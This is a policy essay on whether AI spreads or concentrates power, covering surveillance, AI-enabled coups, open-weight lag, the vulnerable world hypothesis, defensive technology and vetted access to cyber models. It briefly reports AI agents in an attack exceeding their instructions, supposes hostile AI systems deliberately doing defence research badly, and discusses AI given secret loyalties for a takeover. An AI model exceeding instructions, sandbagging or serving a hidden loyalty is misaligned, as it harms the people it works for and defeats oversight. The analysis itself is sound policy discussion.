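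Language models could extend this kind of surveillance from faces to everything people write. Suppose that 10 million people each send 50 messages a day, with 20 words in each (these figures are also invented). If a police reader can check 2,000 messages a day, checking them all takes 250,000 readers. A model that costs 10 cents per million words can do it for $1,000 a day. The model will make mistakes, but they may not deter a government that doesn't mind frightening innocent people.

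### Replacing the people whom rulers need

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building where the plotters' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would need very few human allies. A head of state could insist that the systems obey him personally. Someone who helped build them could give them a secret loyalty and use it once the government depended on them. Or the leaders of an AI project could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or break into military computers.

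These scenarios are hypothetical, and no army has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents do not reliably keep to their instructions, which should worry anyone who hopes to rule through them. But training that made agents more obedient would help a usurper as much as an honest owner.

Rulers also depend on ordinary people for money. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to pay for schools, courts and roads, because educated citizens in a working economy earn more. Some writers fear an "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies get most of their income from AI and lose this reason to invest in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

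Oil states show that this outcome is not automatic. *From Rents to Welfare*, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both later received slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think such differences depend on how threatened rulers feel, because rulers who fear for their survival have a reason to share the money.

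If the Chinese results are right, they make the intelligence curse more worrying, since a government that can suppress unrest has less reason to share. People in democracies have another protection, because they can still vote when they no longer earn wages. Norway, for example, has spread its oil wealth widely. The argument also assumes that AI will replace most paid work, but in the firewall attacks of early 2026, AI replaced routine skill much more than judgement.

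### Cheap copies

Other evidence suggests that AI's abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had been on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points, so the gap had grown a little, if at all.

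Individual scores show that a follower can catch up using far less computation. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148, and Epoch's estimates imply that Moonshot trained it with less than a tenth as much computation. Moonshot also used little more than a quarter of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which scored only 126 in 2023. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 is so large that even a big error would not erase it. Catching up a few months later costs much less than being first, partly because methods spread and followers can train their models on the answers of a leader's model.

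The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen too. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions had dropped about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 a year later. Falling prices make capable models affordable for small users such as village clinics, but they also make mass surveillance of people's messages cheaper.

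The lag varies a lot around the average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test that asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Developers may also train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not, which would make some lagging models look closer to the leading ones than they are. A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses a different index, shows that in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 by June.

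### Whether four months is a long time

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. If ability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead has 2^(L/d) times the follower's ability. With a lag of four months, the leader is 26 per cent more able if ability doubles once a year, twice as able if it doubles every four months, and 16 times as able if it doubles every month. Power can therefore become more concentrated even if the lag stays constant.

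In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to expect slower change. They distinguish inventing new methods from building useful products and from adoption, which happens only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI follows the same course, a company with a four-month lead will lose it long before its customers have reorganised around the product.

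Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave everyone dependent on a few companies, whose failures affect everyone. The two would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent harm and recover from it wherever it comes from. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

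Their argument about adoption is strongest where power depends on many organisations changing how they work. It is weaker for attacks on software, which can succeed without anyone else adopting anything. Some governments also adopt AI quickly. Chinese police, for example, bought facial recognition within months of unrest.

Four months may therefore be a short time for an open-source maintainer with a queue of unpatched flaws, and it is only slightly longer than the 100-day target for a new vaccine. But it may be a long time for someone planning a coup, which can be over in days. These comparisons may also understate a developer's real lead, because they leave out research models that outsiders can't test, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

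### How weak defences strengthen the state

Orwell wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only while there is no answer to it. The distribution of power therefore depends partly on the offence-defence balance. If defences are cheap and work well, a society can let anyone download a capable model. If a few people can do enormous harm before anyone can stop them, a government has a strong reason to restrict the models and monitor their users. Software may therefore allow more openness in the long run than biology.

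Defence can also concentrate power. A small hospital that moves its email to a large cloud company will probably be safer, but one more organisation then depends on that company.

The two dangers may also arrive together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists both new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that a few years of very rapid progress could bring. A government could create such an autocracy by rushing to prevent the weapons.

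### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Orwell writes that before the bomb existed, people had feared that some "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" might blow up civilisation. He thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle could have plunged the world into barbarism, but might also have ended the police state. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a similar bomb and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if anyone could destroy a city using ordinary materials, civilisation would need far stronger policing to survive.

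Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

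He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that some individual or small group causes it. | Nuclear weapons that anyone could make |
| 2a | Powerful states can cause it and have an incentive to do so. | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people each have reason to do something slightly harmful. | A much worse version of global warming |
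| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that someone sets off by accident. | A physics experiment that goes catastrophically wrong |

Morrow's fishing captains are in a small-scale version of type 2b.

The hypothesis depends on three features of the present world. Governments cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom doubts that anyone could halt technological development or change human motives enough to remove the danger. The remaining options are policing that catches almost every attempt, mainly for type 1, and global governance that can bind every state, mainly for type 2. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for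 suspicious behaviour. Winner claimed that some technologies, such as nuclear power, need central control, and Bostrom's argument extends that claim to the whole world.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also accepts the most obvious objection, that global surveillance could produce a tyranny nobody can overthrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance would cut the chance of devastation from 10 per cent to 1 per cent but carry a 20 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. Because it would remove 9 percentage points of one risk and add 20 of the other, surveillance would be the better choice only if lasting tyranny were less than 45 per cent as bad as devastation.

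Surveillance would also flag innocent people. If one person in 10 million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be about 800 of them in a world of 8 billion. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would produce about 8 million false suspects, and the police would have to tell the 800 apart from them.

Other critics can question whether the urn contains any black balls of type 1. Orwell described a reasonable fear, but building the bomb turned out to take an enormous industrial effort. An engineered disease is probably the nearest candidate today, and the 2025 laboratory trial gave little sign that novices with AI were close to making one. These cases offer limited reassurance, because the hypothesis covers everything people may ever invent.

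New defences may also make such control unnecessary. Air filters and masks could stop many engineered diseases without anyone watching what people do at home, though no comparable defence exists against a nuclear explosion. As surveillance gets cheaper, governments may become able to impose the control Bostrom describes, whether or not the danger ever appears.

### Evidence that would decide between the two tendencies

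So far, the ability to use AI has spread within months, while its clearest measured effect on politics has favoured the state. Whether AI does more to spread power or to concentrate it will depend partly on whether the lag of open-weight models stays short, both on tests that developers cannot train for and when the comparison includes the leaders' unreleased models. Even if followers keep up on both measures, AI would still let some people command far more labour than others if a few companies own most of the chips.

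Political effects need separate measurements. If police forces in several countries introduced AI in a random order, researchers could compare unrest in places that had it with places still waiting. The intelligence curse predicts that as a government's income shifts from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies, it will spend less on schools and health, with the largest falls where people cannot vote the government out. The argument about coups would become much more pressing if armies and ministries began giving AI systems jobs in which people can now refuse an illegal order.

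Bostrom's hypothesis depends mainly on how quickly small groups gain the means to cause mass harm compared with how quickly general defences go into use. New laboratory trials could measure the first, and counting the schools and hospitals with good air filtration would begin to measure the second.

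## Proposals to tilt the balance towards defence

Governments, companies and charities can try to give defenders a head start. They have some influence over which technologies people develop, who gets a new AI model first, whether its weights become public, and how quickly people install defences.

### Speeding up the safer technologies

During China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi tried to make wars of conquest impractical by teaching cities to withstand sieges. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* suggests this may have been the earliest attempt to reduce harm from some technologies by speeding up others. Nick Bostrom proposed the modern version of the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues later made it a principle for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development* (2022), which recommends advancing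 technologies that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it.

Some of these technologies make a dangerous technology safer, like the code locks that the United States began adding to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others protect people from it, as seat belts do, or replace it, as solar panels replace coal. Solar power is the best example of success. Governments and researchers supported it for years while it was too expensive to compete, and the price of a panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time total shipments doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89 per cent.

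Sandberg prefers speeding up protection to banning dangerous technologies because bans have a mixed record. They work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment and few people want it. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because anyone could copy the code. A ban also needs almost everyone to comply, whereas a single willing funder can get a defence developed. If there are many possible funders, at least one may well back a project even if each is unlikely to, just as at least one of the 20 capable attackers in the earlier example was likely to succeed.

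The main objection to these proposals is that people often can't tell in advance which technologies will protect them. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used a translation to help design the stealth bomber.

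Sandberg accepts that such predictions are often unreliable but thinks some are easier to make. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be unusually destructive because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. People can also learn from experience when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. Prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which seriously limits its use for AI. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, whereas air filters, DNA-screening programs and programming languages that prevent memory errors are difficult to use for attack. Despite the objection, the principle is therefore still useful for narrow tools like these, but it gives little guidance on whether to build a more capable general model.

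A defence also depends on the cooperation of the people who use it. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the code locks on its nuclear weapons and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

### Defences that need no central authority

In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin's alternative, defensive accelerationism or "d/acc", resembles Bostrom's idea, but *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes that it emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down offence.

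Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, also prefers defences that do not give more power to a central authority. He argues that the centre is often itself a danger, and gives the example of the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He also thinks that when defence is hard, someone is likely to take charge by offering protection and then stay in charge. He would therefore rather have clean air and secure software than the wearable surveillance tags in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

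To illustrate this, Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus from a single breath. The disease dies out even though only about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected.

Buterin has called this approach armouring the sheep instead of hunting down all the wolves. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2025) replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that societies catch murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He would decide case by case. That seems right, and airborne disease is one of the better cases for this approach, since the filters protect everyone in a building without anyone having to identify the attacker.

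Buterin takes more seriously the objection that there may be no time to install all these defences if AI systems much more capable than people arrive within a few years. In that case, he would also support slowing AI down, first by making people legally liable for harm and then, if necessary, by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so a government could not easily exempt its own army.

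This plan conflicts somewhat with Buterin's distrust of central authority, since any one of the three bodies could stop the chips by refusing to sign. He considers it temporary, because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Kokotajlo warns that by the time defences against very capable AI are needed, the most capable AI systems may be doing the research on those defences, and hostile systems could deliberately do that research badly.

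### Choosing who gets a model first

A developer that has built a dual-use model can still decide who uses it first, which security researchers call differential access. The developer might offer a weak model to everyone, a stronger one to users it has checked, and the most dangerous one to a few closely supervised defenders. Even the strictest version of this approach gives some defenders access, because otherwise they would be unprepared when attackers got a similar model elsewhere.

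Anthropic began Project Glasswing with a small group of chosen partners, while OpenAI invites defenders to apply for access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards, and vetted defenders get a version that refuses less. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is the most permissive but not much more capable than GPT-5.5.

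OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks for code to exploit a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. The ordinary model refuses, and the version for vetted defenders writes it. The user then asks to try the exploit on a live website. The version for vetted defenders refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the site and tests it on a local copy. Since the user does not say who owns the website, OpenAI has to rely on its checks on the user.

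In August 2026 OpenAI reorganised vetted access into two tiers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI recommends the first, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders. The second, Daybreak Red, includes a new specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the ordinary model completed 1.5 per cent of a set of defenders' requests, Blue completed 2.0 per cent and the specialist model completed 95 per cent. TechRadar could not verify the figures. If they are right, either the test requests were much riskier than most defenders' work, or Blue adds very little.

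Deciding who counts as a defender is hard. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 claimed to be running legitimate tests, and thieves can steal a real defender's account. OpenAI checks identities, monitors for misuse and requires logins that resist phishing. These measures should stop many impostors but are less likely to stop an approved employee who wants to misuse their access.

The decision can also be political, because a private company's choice of which governments to help can affect their security. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* names NATO, a Ukrainian ministry and the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access. Defenders of vetted access can reply that somebody has to choose who gets the model in order to keep it from attackers. This justifies having a gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper could be a public body that has to explain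 its refusals.

Small organisations tend to get access to AI defences last, partly because they have no contacts at AI companies. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. It also gives its models to security companies such as Sophos and Cloudflare, which use them to protect their own customers. Protection through a security company is probably more useful to a small school or hospital than direct help from OpenAI.

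Vetted access has produced some results. OpenAI reports that the EU's cyber agency used its models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have fixes. Poland's cyber emergency team used the models to help find six in the software of MikroTik routers, and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes blocked the attacks it had observed. In a review that used several companies' models to check 27 software projects, maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent. Defenders are finding real flaws with the models, but nobody has yet measured whether organisations with vetted access suffer fewer break-ins than similar ones without it.

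### What a four-month head start buys

Open-weight models have recently lagged the best closed ones by about four months on general tests. If the lag is similar for hacking, giving defenders early access to the closed models protects only the machines whose owners install a patch within that time.

Suppose that defenders find a flaw on the first day of a head start lasting *L* days, that its patch is ready after *r* days, and that owners update their machines every *T* days, on dates spread evenly over the period. The share of machines with the patch when the head start ends is:

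(L − r) / T, up to a maximum of 100%

With a head start of 120 days, the formula gives these shares:

| How often owners update | Patch ready after 34 days | Patch ready after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 100% | 100% |
| Every 90 days | 96% | 33% |
| Every 180 days | 48% | 17% |
| Once a year | 24% | 8% |

The 34-day column matches the time it took to patch the nginx flaws that Xint reported in October. Many patches take longer. By early November, maintainers had probably patched fewer than half of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May, so a four-month head start would have ended before most of those flaws were patched.

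Getting the slowest owners to update more often can help more than a longer head start. If a patch takes 34 days, an extra month of head start would raise the protected share of machines updated yearly from 24 to 32 per cent, whereas updating them twice a year would raise it to about 48 per cent. The table's figures are also optimistic, because attackers can study a patch as soon as it is public, so machines without it may be in danger well before attackers have an equally capable model.

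Rivals can catch up in less than four months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. But OpenAI also restricted the most dangerous uses of its model, so its release did not necessarily end the defenders' head start. The head start ends when attackers can use an equally capable model without vetting, either because someone publishes the weights or because they find a way round the safeguards.

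### Whether to release the weights

Defenders have good reasons to want open-weight models. A bank can run one on its own computers and search its confidential code without sending that code to another company. Researchers can inspect the model and adapt it to an unusual system, and nobody can later take it away. Open models also help defenders who have not passed a company's vetting. This is a strong argument if ordinary closed models refuse as many security requests as OpenAI's figures suggest. Buterin thinks hostility to open source becomes riskier if one company might gain a dominant AI, and Kokotajlo, who disagrees with him about much else, agrees on this.

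However, the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it, stop users from removing its refusals or see what they do with it. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the spies were using its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company could have noticed.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging the release of an open model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, then estimates how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues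 applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had not made the necessary comparisons.

The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reached a similar view in a July 2024 report that President Biden had requested by executive order. It thought the evidence was too weak to justify restricting open weights at that time. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

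Both documents' assessments of the danger are now mostly of historical interest, because they predate models that can find and exploit zero-days. The marginal-risk test is still useful, but its results are now less reassuring. An open model gives a great deal to attackers who cannot get round the safeguards on a closed model of the same ability, though it adds little for those who can.

The test can also miss harm that builds up over many releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 15 releases increases the expected damage from attacks by 5 per cent over the one before. Each increase looks small, but together they roughly double the expected damage. An analyst can avoid this mistake by also comparing each release with a fixed starting point, such as what attackers could do in 2024. That comparison should include what defenders have gained.

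Government policy has nevertheless remained fairly favourable to open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them and left developers to decide whether to release their models. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

Delaying the release of models that are good at finding software flaws seems a reasonable compromise. Vetted defenders could use the model first, and the developer could publish the weights once the most important flaws were patched. But the delay achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

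The case for openness is weaker for models that could help someone make a contagious disease, because defenders cannot fix weaknesses in the human body the way they can patch software. Developers could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data. This is harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, although someone who has the missing material could train a copy of the model on it. Leaving out dangerous knowledge would not work well for software security, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

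### Paying for repairs and installing them

Open-source maintainers need time to check reports and write patches. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models across the project, in addition to its cash donations to open-source organisations. He also says that the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman was sceptical of AI at first but later called some AI-written patches "pretty good". Of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, the share with a patch doubled between May and November, but nobody has shown how much of this was due to the funding.

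Money can also go to the wrong projects. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, which gives the most money to projects with many small donors. He accepts the criticism that it becomes a popularity contest, in which well-known applications get funded and the obscure components they depend on get nothing. He now suggests asking jurors which of two components contributed more to a given piece of software, and using AI to extend their answers to thousands of other components. This would suit security, where a small, neglected component can expose many machines, but he presents no evidence that it has sped up repairs.

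Automatic updates seem to get new versions of software installed sooner. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei used Google's server records to see which versions of web browsers people were running. Three weeks after a release, 97 per cent of people using Google's Chrome had the new version, compared with 24 per cent of people using Opera. Chrome updated itself without asking, while Opera made users reinstall the whole browser. Duebendorfer worked for Google, and people who chose Chrome may have differed from other users, but the gap is large. The study did not measure whether faster installation reduced break-ins.

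A bad automatic update can damage many computers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Suppliers can limit this risk by updating a small share of machines first and stopping if they fail. Automatic updates released this way are sensible for most office computers, but a hospital may still want to test an update before installing it on life-support machines.

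### Making someone liable

Software makers often bear little of the cost when a flaw in their product lets an intruder in. They would have more reason to sell safer products and supply updates if victims could sue them. Buterin favours liability over rules that single out particular models, because such rules quickly go out of date. California's SB-1047 bill, for example, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but he points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a high-quality model for $6 million.

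Buterin would make the users of AI liable first, because they decide what it does. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider making the companies that build or offer the models liable. He suggests liability, too, for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, while causing catastrophic harm. This would give owners a strong reason to secure their equipment, but it could also ruin a small hospital that was itself a victim. A fairer version would make the supplier pay if it had failed to provide a patch, and the owner only if it had ignored one that was easy to install.

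The European Union is trying liability for suppliers. A 2024 directive lets people claim compensation for injury, property damage and lost data caused by defective software, and a maker's failure to provide security updates can count as a defect. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, so it has had no measurable effect yet. It exempts free, open-source software that volunteers develop outside any business, which addresses the concern that liability would deter them from contributing.

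### The UK's Cyber Shield

The British government wants to use AI to find and repair cyber security weaknesses across the country. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) first mentioned the Cyber Shield in April 2026 and is developing it with the technology ministry. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, some AI agents would search for weaknesses the way an attacker does, while others would contain attacks and make repairs. They would share what they learned between organisations, scan important networks and block malicious websites nationwide.

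The agents could work for the NCSC or under the control of individual organisations, so the system could be less centralised than its name suggests. The NCSC plans to test it first with government bodies and critical industries. It has not yet published results and says the project faces "significant delivery challenges".

The plan depends on agents making quick changes to live systems, which Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, considers an unsolved problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are another reason for caution, since a defensive agent that exceeds its instructions could cut off a hospital as effectively as an intruder could. The NCSC accepts that the agents must be reliable and able to explain what they do. If it follows its own advice on automation, it will start with actions that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a website.

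Security professionals who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the aim but doubted that organisations with old equipment could keep up. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on what the scans found. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, whose team breaks into clients' systems to test them, said he often finds weak passwords and badly configured systems rather than missing patches. A national scan could find some of these weaknesses, including firewalls with management pages open to the internet. An attacker broke into 600 such firewalls in early 2026. The owners would still have to close the pages or let an agent do it.
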